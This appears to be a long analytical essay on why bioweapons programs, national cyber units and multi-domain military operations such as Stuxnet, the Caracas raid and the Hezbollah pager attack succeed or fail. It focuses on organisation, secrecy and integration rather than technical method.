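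The trouble was higher up, where about a dozen agencies had a say in decisions and disagreed about what the program was for. Nobody managed it as a whole. Officials reorganised it several times, coordinated it poorly and generally gave it low priority, so projects stopped and started. On her theory, reorganising a program damages skill as well as schedules, because it splits up people who have learned to work together.

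The program also lacked anyone like General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. Groves kept political leaders informed about what the scientists could and couldn't do, which helped keep money and support steady. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that even the Manhattan Project had to compete for funds and materials. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, one of the roundtable reviewers, wanted her to say more about Robert Oppenheimer, who did a different kind of integration. As director of the Los Alamos laboratory, Oppenheimer worked with the staff to connect the project's separate parts and keep bureaucracy to a minimum. An earlier draft of her book called such people "transactional engineers", but she cut the material for space.

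The United States ended up with a small arsenal of bombs filled with half a dozen agents, and no missiles to carry the agents. One toxin weapon lost some of its potency on release. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes growing protest over American use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam when Nixon decided to end the program, so his decision is weak evidence that the weapons themselves had failed.

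### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq's biological program started with competent scientists, but not in the right specialties; one was a cancer expert. The government later replaced many of them with people it trusted politically. Failure brought severe punishment, so the staff reported fake results, as some of their Soviet counterparts had done.

In South Africa's program, by contrast, the director, Wouter Basson, had complete freedom from political and military authorities and used it to divert the program's resources for personal gain. A dentist ran one of the facilities because he was loyal to Basson.

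| Program | Length and cost | Staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years, $35 billion | Tens of thousands, including many experts who were kept apart | Large stocks of weapons based on natural agents; none based on engineered ones |
| United States | 27 years, $700 million | Experts who could talk freely under divided management | Small arsenal with half a dozen agents |
| Iraq | About 20 years, over $80 million in the last five | About 100 people, chosen increasingly for loyalty | Bombs that would have destroyed most of the agent inside them |
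| South Africa | 12 years, over $30 million | Scientists without weapons experience under a corrupt director | Poisons for assassinations |

The costs are Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's figures. They come from different decades, so they are useful only as a rough guide to scale.

The South African program may not have failed. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who studies nuclear proliferation, argues in the roundtable that its main task was to develop assassination weapons, and that death squads linked to the apartheid government used them extensively. Hymans accepts that the program probably could not have achieved anything more ambitious, but thinks a government with more ambitious aims would have organised it differently.

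### What did secrecy cost?

Compartmentalisation made it hard for scientists to find out who could help with a problem. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued in *Barriers to bioweapons* that covert programs suffer most from poor organisation because they have to restrict the spread of knowledge even further. Covert programs also choose staff for loyalty, since a brilliant scientist who defects can expose the whole program. A loyal but incompetent manager can then use the secrecy rules to hide poor results from the leadership.

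Critics often say that the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, merely drove weapons programs underground. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that hidden programs are harder to detect, but thinks that going underground also made them less effective.

Secrecy doesn't always do this much damage. The Manhattan Project was also highly secret, yet it produced a bomb. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history suggests that programs do best when their people work close together and talk freely, which a government can allow inside a guarded site. The Soviet authorities put barriers around the whole program, but also between its institutes and between colleagues.

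The Soviet barriers did serve their main purpose, secrecy. Outsiders knew very little about the program until the first defection in 1989, according to the Arms Control Association review. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, by investigators of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, says that building or concealing a program is "not that difficult" for a country or terrorist organisation with modest biological industry. But a country might find it fairly easy to start and hide a program and still spend decades failing to produce a reliable weapon.

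### What would have counted as success?

Calling the Soviet program a failure sounds odd, given what it reportedly produced. Zilinskas lists nine agents that its first generation turned into weapons. Lynn Eden, a historical sociologist who introduced the roundtable, cites a defector's claim that the country made "hundreds of tons" of anthrax bacteria and scores of tons of plague and smallpox.

Hymans criticizes the book for lacking a clear standard for when a program has succeeded. The 1979 Sverdlovsk leak might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the city. Hymans infers from the American and Soviet cases that weapons of mass death are easier to make than battlefield weapons, which have to hit a target, take effect predictably and spare friendly troops.

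Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a footnote defines success as a weapon that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and she concedes that the definition belonged in the main text. By that standard the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, while Iraq and South Africa did not. She adds that Sverdlovsk was an accident with an agent still under development, and that an agent alone is not a weapon. Her reply clarifies the definition but leaves most of Hymans's worry unresolved. It also limits what the book can claim about the two largest programs, which met its standard and fell short only relative to their budgets and what their generals wanted. That shortfall would have mattered little to the people they might have attacked.

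Hymans also asks how the badly run Soviet program achieved anything, and suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped, because scientists in scattered institutes could avoid some of Moscow's interference, while those in Iraq's small program could not escape Saddam Hussein's. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this. She says that political representatives sat in every Soviet facility, and that South Africa shows freedom from interference doesn't guarantee good work. She credits certain directors and politicians who worked around the system. But those directors fit Hymans's theory quite well, since a director can protect an institute more easily if it is far from the centre. Fragmentation could have protected good work and also stopped it from spreading.

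Montgomery wanted a table comparing every program on every factor, to show which factors are necessary for success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a table might oversimplify the complex ways the factors interact. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test. The book has about eight factors and five cases, so some combination of factors can explain almost any outcome. Alex Spelling, a historian of the Cold War, adds that a different measure might cast doubt on the claim that the superpowers made no significant gains.

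Philip Egert, who has worked on weapons design, thinks the framework suits states better than terrorist groups. It leaves out reliable electricity, for example, and the temptation to use explosives instead of spending years on a weapon that may never work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agreed that both factors were worth studying, though she pointed out that Soviet laboratories had power cuts too. Her only terrorist case, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, operated more like a state than most such groups.

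Montgomery also asked whether governments should let hostile states waste money on biological weapons. She objected that this would amount to promoting banned weapons, that American intelligence has a poor record of judging such programs, and that something unachievable in one place may be achievable elsewhere.

### Poor management or low demand?

Low priority explains much of the American result. The armed forces never agreed on what biological weapons were for, and Egert suspects that the program and military doctrine were mismatched from the beginning. The Soviet program of the 1960s also had little support from the generals, and Lysenko's influence had damaged Soviet biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that by then the program had achieved about as much as the American one, despite a 20-year head start. Weak demand and bad biology could explain much of that shortfall even if the program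 was well managed. This doesn't refute her framework, which includes political priority, but it does make management a less important cause.

The Soviet program after the early 1970s is a better test because it had high-level support and enormous funding. It still didn't produce the engineered weapons that were its main goal, and low priority can't explain that failure. A lack of doctrine might explain why the armed forces had no clear use for the weapons, but it hardly explains why the laboratories couldn't develop them.

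The science was also hard. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye mention that the drug company Amgen failed to reproduce 89 percent of the findings from 53 major cancer papers, and Amgen did not work under KGB oversight as Soviet laboratories did. Some of the Soviet failure would probably have happened even under excellent management, but too little evidence survives to say how much.

In the four programs, money and experts alone did not produce integration. This doesn't prove that better managers would have given the generals what they wanted, or that a badly managed program is harmless.

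### Do newer tools weaken the argument?

While Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing her book, biologists announced CRISPR, a much easier and more precise way to edit genes. Eden asks whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claims about tacit knowledge will hold for such tools. Eden suggests examining each tool separately to learn what skills, equipment and management it still requires, how often it makes errors and what causes them.

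Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that tools remove the need for skill. She said on the Hear This Idea podcast that even the standard machine for copying DNA automates only the temperature changes. New tools also create problems, and users need experience to tell whether the tool or their own technique is at fault. She would worry more about a technology that made living agents behave predictably, because it would remove a difficulty that nuclear and chemical weapons don't have.

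Montgomery points out that so much went wrong in the Soviet program that its trouble with genetic engineering is weak evidence of what a well-run program could do.

Tools could also change the organisation. The podcast's host suggested that automation might let a smaller team do the same work. By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reasoning, a smaller team would have fewer handovers and fewer secrets to keep from its members, so a tool could make integration easier even if nobody learned any laboratory skills from it. A tool that needs its own specialist would make integration harder, since the team would have one more person to recruit, trust and coordinate.

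## What does a national cyber unit need besides hackers?

Governments have struggled to build units that can carry out serious cyber attacks, even though a cyber weapon doesn't need the fermenters, test island and bomb casings that the Soviet biological program needed. Hiring good hackers is not enough, because governments have struggled mostly for reasons other than a lack of clever code.

In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022), Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, counted more than 40 states that had publicly created some kind of military cyber command, and at least a dozen more that planned to. He distinguishes espionage from "cyber effect operations", which disrupt, manipulate or destroy something. According to American University's *Book Review* of his book *No Shortcuts*, only seven states had carried out operations of the second kind: Iran, Israel, North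 Korea, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. That figure is probably too low because it can include only known operations, but most commands still seem to do little of the work they were created for.

### The five elements

Smeets lists five things that an effective cyber force needs. An exploit, in his list, is a way of using a flaw in software.

| Element | What it covers | Example |
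|---|---|---|
| People | Hackers and everyone who supports, advises or directs them | Lawyers who helped write the mission checklist for a 2016 US operation against Islamic State's use of the internet |
| Exploits | Ways into a system, and ways to gain more access once inside | A publicly known flaw that Russian hackers used against a Ukrainian electricity substation in 2016 |
| Toolset | The programs that do the work | Malware that the British spy agency GCHQ developed to get into Belgacom, a Belgian phone company |
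| Infrastructure | Servers, databases, and places to train and test | A GCHQ database of computers used by the engineers who run networks around the world |
| Organisational structure | How the unit divides its work and relates to the rest of the state | Britain's National Cyber Force, which brings military and intelligence staff together |

Smeets considers people the most important element of a cyber unit. The technical staff look for flaws, write tools, run operations, test software and maintain computers. Many of their colleagues may never write any code. Front-office staff register accounts and buy tools from private companies. Linguists and analysts use their knowledge of the target country or organisation to work out how people there will react. Target specialists, known as "targeteers", nominate targets, estimate the harm to bystanders and make sure the operation doesn't interfere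 with somebody else's. The unit also needs administrators to recruit staff, deal with other agencies and talk to the press.

A national cyber unit also needs strategists to connect its work to a political purpose. Smeets points out that American hackers could wipe every server at an Iranian oil company without changing Iran's foreign policy.

Lawyers train the staff, review plans and monitor operations. They may need many conversations with commanders and operators to understand a plan well enough to approve it responsibly. Malware that spreads by itself is especially hard to vet because it is difficult to recall once released.

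A government that cares less about the law needs fewer of these people. According to American University, states with modest skills and few scruples can attack whatever their existing tools work on. States under tighter constraints choose a target first, then study it and build tools to fit. Part of Smeets's long staff list is therefore needed only to keep operations precise and legal. A criminal gang could do without the lawyers, but it would still need someone who understood the target if it wanted to have a particular effect on it.

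Smeets thinks exploits get too much attention, especially zero-days, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, said in a talk that persistence and focus would get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. Smeets quotes the researcher Jason Healey, who estimated in 2016 that the US government probably kept dozens of zero-days a year, not hundreds or thousands.

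Known flaws stay useful to attackers because repairs take time. Makers of industrial control systems have taken about 150 days on average to issue a fix, which their customers then have to install. *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests* (Healey 2026) gives an average patching time of 243 days, only slightly below the earlier figure of 252. The time between the first report of a flaw and its first use by attackers fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 2.6 days in 2026. If getting in is becoming easier for everyone, the other four elements should increasingly distinguish strong units from weak ones.

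Infrastructure costs vary widely. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure for targeting people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. A cyber range, a simulated network for training and testing, costs far more. In Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets said that many European ranges cost a couple of million, while the US Army was investing a billion in one. He considers a large range one of the better outward signs of cyber ability because a small one can only crudely imitate a real target.

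### Why do so few commands carry out attacks?

Smeets told Hear This Idea that the difficulty of a cyber attack depends mostly on how specific its goal is. Anyone with a hammer can steal a handbag from some parked car on a dark street. Stealing a particular bag from a particular moving car at 2 pm takes planning, surveillance and a reliable way to stop the car. Untargeted cyber attacks are like the first theft, and a beginner can manage them after one hacking course. Military commanders usually want a specific target hit at a specific time, because other forces may be depending on the result.

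Many Western cyber commands can't practise on real targets. Those in Germany and the Netherlands need a mandate from parliament and may not operate in peacetime, even to spy. This makes it hard to recruit good hackers, train them and stop them leaving for private companies. The Dutch cyber command had never deployed independently when Smeets gave the interview, although the country evidently had talented hackers in its well-regarded intelligence service.

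Hacking is also hard to teach because much of the skill is tacit. Some governments believed a six-week course was enough, while others concluded that operators needed at least a year. Many of the best hackers learned by playing around as children, which is difficult to turn into a curriculum. Armed forces also like routine because it makes behaviour predictable and lawful, but hackers succeed by doing something unexpected.

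A state may, however, be capable of attacks it hasn't carried out. Its government may doubt that an attack would be worth the trouble, or fear breaking the law. The United States prepared a plan called Nitro Zeus to damage infrastructure across Iran if nuclear negotiations failed, but never used it. Smeets has no doubt that an unrestrained American attack could do great harm. But an untested plan might fail, and even people with access to classified information disagree about how well past operations worked. Former US defence secretary Ash Carter thought that cyber operations against Islamic State were often ineffective, while some generals rated them highly. Smeets notes that a general responsible for such operations may be more inclined to praise them.

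### Stuxnet as a joint project

Much of the work behind the Stuxnet malware had little to do with computers. The malware damaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted it.

The attackers first needed to know the plant. Israel contributed its signals intelligence service, Unit 8200, and had "deep intelligence" about Natanz that was vital to the plan, according to the encyclopaedia article *Operation Olympic Games*. Hacking alone could not have provided all of this intelligence, as Slayton (2017) explains in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, because much of what engineers know about running industrial machinery is tacit and can't be copied from a computer. Collecting it takes spies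 on the ground, which is expensive and risky.

Then somebody had to turn the intelligence into a plan for damaging machines. Smeets told Hear This Idea that the Americans and Israelis rebuilt the plant's equipment and repeatedly tested their code on it. They used centrifuges that had belonged to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. Nuclear scientists had to make sure that the copy matched the original, because code that worked on an inaccurate copy could still have failed in the attack.

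The control computers at the plant Stuxnet targeted weren't connected to the internet, so the code needed help to reach them. Smeets recounts that a Dutch mole posing as a mechanic collected information that the attackers used to update and install the malware. Stuxnet was therefore a cross-domain attack, although it is famous as a cyber one. Each step also depended on the one before it, since wrong information from inside the plant would have made the rig used to test the code inaccurate, and an inaccurate rig would have led to faulty code.

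The operation also needed political approval. It began under President George W. Bush and passed to Barack Obama, who worried about whether it was legal under international law. Quite a few lawyers took part, and until 2018 an American operation of this kind required the president's consent. Obama saw it as an option between more talks and bombing. American officials also hoped that involving Israel deeply would keep it from launching its own air strike. Working with a second government meant coordinating more people and sharing the secret more widely, but without Israel the operation would have lost its best intelligence and one of its purposes.

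The attackers also exploited how the plant's managers dealt with failure. The centrifuges broke at seemingly random times, so Iranian scientists blamed the breakdowns on their own mistakes, and some lost their jobs.

### What did it cost, and how much damage did it do?

Nobody has published a budget or a staff list for Stuxnet. After analyzing the code, the security company Symantec guessed in 2011 that five to ten core developers had worked on it for about six months, not counting managers and testers. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, cites later forensic evidence that development took five years. Neither figure covers the spies, the nuclear engineers or the people who built the test plant, so the number of programmers is a poor guide to the size of the operation.

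Slayton estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. Intelligence was the main expense, and both sides spent more on skilled labour than on technology. In one cost model, Stuxnet instead cost Iran seven dollars for every dollar the attackers spent. Either estimate could be wrong, because the attackers' accounts are secret. Slayton adds that cost alone is a poor measure, because both sides considered Iran's nuclear program worth far more than they spent on attacking or protecting it.

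Estimates of the physical damage are fairly consistent. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, puts it at about 980 centrifuges, one-fifth of those at the plant. According to *Operation Olympic Games*, the malware temporarily stopped about 1,000 of 5,000. Chris Morton, in a chapter of the cyber conflict history *A Fierce Domain*, writes that the malware could "cripple" Iran's enrichment program. That sounds too strong if about four-fifths of the centrifuges escaped damage.

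Estimates of the delay vary much more. Early claims put it at three to five years, and the Cato Institute reports that later assessments reduced this to months. Lewis (2020) estimates a year and a half to two years, while Slayton estimates less than three months. The delay is hard to measure because it depends on how fast Iran would have progressed without the attack. The time that engineers lost looking for faults in their own work is also harder to estimate than the number of broken machines.

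### Did Stuxnet show that such attacks are hard, or that they work?

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argued in a 2013 article that Stuxnet contradicts the popular idea that cyber weapons help weak states match strong ones. In his view, turning code into a weapon is so complex that attacks are harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally assume, and cyber weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. He also argued that states find cyber attacks most attractive when deterrence is working, and that social and technical uncertainties could greatly reduce the revolutionary potential of cyber weapons.

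Other scholars were more impressed that Stuxnet worked at all. Experts had long predicted that code could damage physical equipment, and had shown it under controlled conditions. Segal stresses in *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet* that it had happened "in the wild". Lucas Kello, an international relations scholar at Oxford, thinks that cyber weapons widen the range of harm that states can do short of war. Lindsay and Kello debate the point in *A Cyber Disagreement*.

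Stuxnet was difficult and successful, at least as sabotage, so the disagreement is mostly about what will happen next. The optimists about cyber weapons are right if such attacks get much easier once somebody has carried one out, but the record since then gives them limited support. Smeets and his interviewer on Hear This Idea were struck that people still cite Stuxnet as the main example nearly 20 years later. Secrecy and better defence could each explain some of this. An Iranian engineer whose centrifuges fail today will suspect malware immediately, so a copy of the operation would lack the surprise that helped the original.

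Healey objects to relying so heavily on one elite operation, which he compares to studying the world's car industry by looking only at Rolls-Royce. Most attackers go after many victims through the same flaw and don't care which ones succumb. Healey points out that computer worms caused astounding disruption between 1998 and 2005. No state was responsible for the ones he lists, and teenagers wrote several of them. But he agrees with Lindsay that strategic effects against well-defended targets are difficult to achieve. His criticism therefore limits Lindsay's argument to precise attacks on hard targets, which need integration most.

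In *Age of Deception*, Lindsay (2025) now treats operations like Stuxnet as "secret statecraft", the organised use of deception, rather than warfare. He argues that success depends less on sophisticated technology than on political context, clandestine organisation and vulnerable institutions in the target country. Healey finds this more convincing than the older account because it explains the operation's purpose. Stuxnet helped hold Israel back from a preventive war and encouraged Iran to negotiate. By that standard, even a delay of a few months might have been worthwhile, though it is hard to show that Stuxnet, rather than sanctions or diplomacy, changed anybody's decision.

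*Stuxnet revisited again* (2025) is more sceptical of the whole debate. It describes how American and other Western policy still relies on an "imagined utility" of cyber operations that grew out of the single case of Stuxnet.

### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, also at ETH Zurich, has a more general explanation for why cyber operations disappoint. He regards them as a form of subversion, like planting a spy in a ministry. The attacker secretly gets into a system that somebody else designed and makes it harm its owner. This is cheaper and less risky than war, but it usually ends once it is discovered, because the victim can arrest the spy or delete the malware.

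The need for secrecy limits three things. Speed is the time from starting an operation to producing an effect. Intensity combines how badly an operation affects each target with how many targets it affects. Control means control over the system and over what happens when the attacker interferes with it. Maschmeyer argues that, other things being equal, gaining more of one tends to cost some of the other two:

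| What the attacker maximises | What usually suffers |
|---|---|
| Speed and intensity | Control: little time to study the target, and more mistakes and unintended damage |
| Speed and control | Intensity: only small effects on less sensitive targets |
| Intensity and control | Speed: years of preparation, during which the victim may discover the operation |

Hackers may be even less able than spies to rush an operation. A spy who is short of time can blackmail somebody or force a door, but a hacker can't use force to make faulty code work.

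Stuxnet belongs in the last row. The attackers wanted to severely damage one well-protected plant without revealing themselves, and they took about five years. They had that much time because Iran's enrichment program was also slow. A government that needed the centrifuges stopped within a month could not have used this method.

The attackers had good control over the malware's damage but poor control over its spread. It spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it. Organisations in other countries, including the United States, had to pay to clean their computers, but the malware's destructive part didn't activate on those machines. Maschmeyer's single variable for control covers both damage and spread, although giving up speed gave the attackers control only over the damage.

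One case can't establish a trade-off, since that requires comparing operations. Maschmeyer compared five Russian operations in Ukraine. He also allows for rare "unicorn" operations by exceptionally skilled and lucky hackers. This exception is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a fast, powerful and well-controlled attack could count as a unicorn.

*Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (Healey, 2022) accepted the trade-offs but objected that the conclusion that cyber operations have limited usefulness ignored several key factors. *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022) replied that every operation based on secret exploitation faces the trilemma, so cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. A Lawfare review of Maschmeyer's later book made the stronger claim that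 cyber operations often work less well than older methods of subversion and sometimes carry a greater risk of escalation.

The trade-off between speed, intensity and control applies "other things being equal", and organisation is one of the things that can differ between units. A unit that already has a test range, engineers on staff and an agent near the target can prepare a given attack faster than one starting from nothing, without accepting more mistakes. It still faces the trade-off, but from a better starting position. This advantage is part of the difference between the top and bottom of RAND's OC scale.

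### Where does a cyber unit belong?

Governments have kept reorganising their cyber forces, partly because hacking serves organisations with conflicting aims. Intelligence agencies want to take information from a network without being noticed, while militaries want to disrupt or damage it. Victims who see the effects of an attack usually realise that someone has broken in, so a military attack may end a spying operation on the same network.

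Healey was at the Pentagon in 1998, when the US Air Force was trying to make cyber operations a normal part of its work. The staff had to decide whether cyber operations were a kind of intelligence or warfare. The Air Force and the Pentagon have changed their minds about this many times since.

Smeets favours close ties between military cyber units and intelligence services. Intelligence services work every day in peacetime, so staff in a combined organisation can keep practising and have a reason to stay. He told Hear This Idea that Britain's National Cyber Force showed signs of having thought this problem through. In a review for American University, Jake Sepich writes that Smeets also warns that mixing military and espionage work raises the risk of exposure and may alarm other states, which can no longer tell whether an intruder has come to spy or to prepare an attack. Sepich doubts that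 this would lead to a spiral of attacks, because cyber tools often have to fit a particular target and a frightened state can't simply stockpile them like bombs. He also thinks large states have little reason to worry when a small one merges its agencies.

China tried a broader merger on the last day of 2015, when it created the Strategic Support Force to join space, cyber and electronic warfare (the jamming and deception of radios and radars). Until then, cyber spies and jamming specialists had belonged to different departments of the military's General Staff, and most space units to the department that managed weapons. The new force had one branch for space and another for cyber and electronic warfare. The idea was that satellites, computer networks and radio signals all carry the information that modern forces depend on, so a single headquarters should protect China's and disrupt the enemy's.

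China dissolved the Strategic Support Force in April 2024. The space branch became the Aerospace Force, the cyber branch became the Cyberspace Force, and a new Information Support Force took charge of the networks that connect the rest of the military. All three report directly to the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces.

Officials described what the new forces were for but did not say what had been wrong with the old one. Xi called the Information Support Force a key support for coordinating the military's information networks. The defence ministry said the Cyberspace Force would defend national networks against intrusion and the Aerospace Force would strengthen the country's ability to use space.

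The new structure removed a headquarters between the country's leaders and the units they wanted to command, which may be one reason for the change. That headquarters may also have added management without doing much to integrate the space and cyber branches, which had remained separate inside the old force. Giving the military's own networks to a separate force suggests that they had received too little attention. Distrust may have played a part too, since the change followed a 2023 purge of senior officers elsewhere in the military, but there is no public proof of this.

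China undid only part of the merger, keeping cyber espionage, cyber attack and electronic warfare together in the Cyberspace Force and moving space operations into a separate force. This fits Smeets's view that hackers who spy and hackers who attack benefit from working in one organisation, and suggests that the case for putting them under the same commander as satellite operators was weaker. China has not fought a major war under either arrangement, so it is too early to tell whether the separate forces cooperate better than the combined one did.

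## How do states combine several domains in one operation?

China's new forces haven't fought together yet, but other states have recently carried out joint operations that became public in unusual detail. In September 2024, Israel blew up pagers that it had secretly sold to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks. In January 2026, US forces seized the president of Venezuela. In October 2026, hackers whom the FBI links to North Korea stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Each of the four operations seems to have taken at least about five months to prepare.

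### The raid on Caracas

Early on 3 January 2026, US helicopters landed at President Nicolás Maduro's compound in Caracas. Troops seized Maduro and his wife, both under US indictment, and flew them to a warship. Much of the public record rests on the account that General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, gave at a press conference later that day. According to Defense One's *How ‘Absolute Resolve’ harnessed 150 aircraft and more* (2026), over 150 aircraft took off from about 20 bases and warships. Caine said that the failure of one component "would have endangered the entire mission".

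Intelligence work began months before the raid. Just Security's *U.S. Intelligence in a Post-Maduro Venezuela* reports that the CIA apparently had a spy among the people closest to Maduro, and that a CIA team inside Venezuela had been following his movements since August. Caine said that the intelligence agencies learned how Maduro travelled, what he ate and what pets he kept. The National Security Agency helped with locations and listened for signs that Venezuela was moving troops or switching on radar, according to an official cited in Nextgov/FCW's *US developed ‘non-kinetic’ cell ahead of Venezuela mission to push cyber operations*. *Eight Military Takeaways from the Maduro Raid*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, cites reports that a network of agents also placed equipment such as jammers before US forces arrived. If those reports are right, human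 intelligence helped defeat the air defences.

Special forces practised in Kentucky on a mock-up of the compound, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Overwatch’ from space, cyber ops foundational to Maduro mission*. The force was ready by early December, but bad weather delayed the raid, according to Breaking Defense's *150 aircraft, cyber effects and ‘overwhelming force’* (2026). ABC News reported that the planners had also considered Christmas Day, then postponed the raid while the US military bombed targets in Nigeria. During the delay of about a month, the spy had to stay hidden, Maduro had to keep to habits the planners knew, and a very large number of people had to keep the plan secret. The administration told senior members of Congress only after the raid had begun.

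President Trump gave the order at 10:46 pm Eastern time. The helicopters flew 100 feet above the water, and as they neared the coast, Space Command and Cyber Command began "layering different effects" to open a path for them. Aircraft then bombed air defences. The helicopters landed at 1:01 am and came under fire, which hit one aircraft but did not bring it down. By 3:29 am the force was back over the sea with its prisoners. No Americans died, and Cuba said it lost 32 members of its armed forces and intelligence services.

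Space Command had the least visible role. It told Breaking Defense that satellites provided positioning and communications, and that it gave "overwatch", which can include telling troops where enemy forces and radars are. Todd Harrison, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks the command also watched for missile launches and countered attempts to jam GPS, but he inferred this from what it normally does.

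### The non-kinetic effects cell

Planners also had to fit the cyber and jamming units into the operation. Brigadier General Ryan Messer told a Senate subcommittee in late January that the Joint Staff, which supports Caine, had spent the previous six months developing a "non-kinetic effects cell". The cell is meant to bring cyber operations, jamming and other military disruption without physical force into the planning and execution of any operation, anywhere in the world.

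Messer said air operations centres had such cells before, but they usually sat in a back room. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’*, he recalled that planners seldom asked them for much until they wanted to "sprinkle" some cyber onto an operation, which was probably too late to be useful. In CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the raid likely took months of work on cyber targets and only days on the targets for bombs and missiles. Unlike a bomber crew, a hacking team that joins a plan in its final week may be unable to reach any target the planners care about.

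The cell addressed a plausible problem, but the evidence that it worked is weak because Messer and his fellow witnesses were describing their own reforms to the senators who oversee them. The cell was only one part of the planning. Intelligence agencies set up crisis teams to support Special Operations Command and Southern Command, which covers Latin America, and law enforcement officials also joined the planning.

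### What did the hackers do?

Trump said that the lights of Caracas went off "due to a certain expertise that we have", which many reports took to mean a cyberattack. A *New York Times* report, quoted in Takshashila Institution's *Chasing the Cyber Enigma in Venezuela* (2026), cited US officials briefed on the operation, who said that a cyberattack caused the blackout and that the Pentagon had also been able to let the power come back on. Cyber Command said only that it was "proud to support" the raid, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026).

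Physical damage could also explain the blackout in Caracas. Photographs and videos show heavy damage to at least three electricity substations, including what appeared to be bullet holes, and the experts who spoke to CyberScoop agreed that this alone could have caused the power cuts. The blackout may also have been smaller than Trump implied. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer whose team works in the country, said that power returned within minutes in a few areas and after a couple of hours in others. The quick recoveries are consistent with a reversible cyberattack and the slower ones with physical damage, and both could have happened. Montgomery suggested that hackers may have tried to cut the power before the missiles arrived so that more of them would get through.

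Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, argues in the institute's *Layered Ambiguity* that outsiders can only speculate about what Cyber Command did, which could have been reconnaissance, disruption or both. Even if a cyberattack did cause the blackout, she doubts that it mattered much to the outcome. The raid depended on disabling air defences, which jamming or bombs could do whether or not the city had electricity. If an operation already includes bombers, bombing a substation is also more reliable than hacking it. Hurel sees cyber as more useful for studying the target beforehand, for causing confusion at the start, or as a backup if another method failed.

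Hurel also calls Venezuela a "degraded target". Its power grid had been failing for years, with a huge blackout in 2019 that most experts blamed on decay, and nobody outside the country knows how many of its air defence systems worked. The Modern War Institute is more impressed by the raid, because Venezuela had one of the most extensive air defence networks in Latin America, with mostly Russian equipment. But it warns against extending the lesson to a major war. The helicopters could fly low over the city because nobody there had large numbers of drones to send against them, and the elite units that carried out the raid are few. The raid is good evidence that the United States can integrate many domains for one night against a weak opponent, but it is little guide to what would happen if the opponent could disrupt several parts of the plan at once.

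### Hiding weapons in ordinary freight

Israel and Ukraine used far less firepower, and both delivered their weapons through their targets' own supply networks. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon and parts of Syria, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Hezbollah had issued both devices to its members, partly because it feared that Israel was tracking their mobile phones. Lebanese authorities counted at least 37 dead, including children, and nearly 3,000 injured. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged two months later that he had approved the operation.

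Two retired officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, described the planning to the American television programme *60 Minutes*. The walkie-talkies came first, about ten years before the explosions. Mossad began work on the pagers in 2022, after learning that Hezbollah was buying pagers from a Taiwanese company. It set up front companies to make a version under the Taiwanese brand, advertised it, and used a saleswoman whom Hezbollah already trusted and who knew nothing about the plot. Engineers tested the devices on dummies. The officers had obvious reasons to embellish their account, but the licensing arrangement and one of the front companies, in Hungary, had already come to light within days of the attack.

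Each contribution was useless without the others. The engineers could build a convincing pager, but Hezbollah had to buy it, and the sales operation needed to know what Hezbollah wanted. Timing then became a problem. Press reports at the time said that Israel had meant to detonate the pagers at the start of a full-scale war, but did so early because it feared that Hezbollah had become suspicious. If so, the preparation succeeded, but the pagers did not go off at the start of an air and ground campaign as planned, though one began days later.

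Ukraine's operation, called Spider's Web, took 18 months. On 1 June 2025, drones flew out of wooden cabins on the backs of trucks parked near Russian air bases. Some of the bases were thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine used 117 drones, each with its own operator. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, ran the operation under its head, Vasyl Malyuk, who reported to Zelensky. Its people smuggled the parts into Russia, assembled them there, and hired drivers who reportedly didn't know what they were carrying. Zelensky said the people who helped inside Russia left before the attack.

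The SBU claimed that it had hit 41 aircraft. US officials told Reuters that the number was closer to 20, with about 10 destroyed. Even the lower estimate includes bombers that Russia no longer builds. Russia's defence ministry named five regions where drones had attacked and said that it had repelled them in three. The ministry's claim is self-serving, but the known damage was concentrated at the bases in the other two regions. The operation succeeded even though three of the five attacks may have achieved little.

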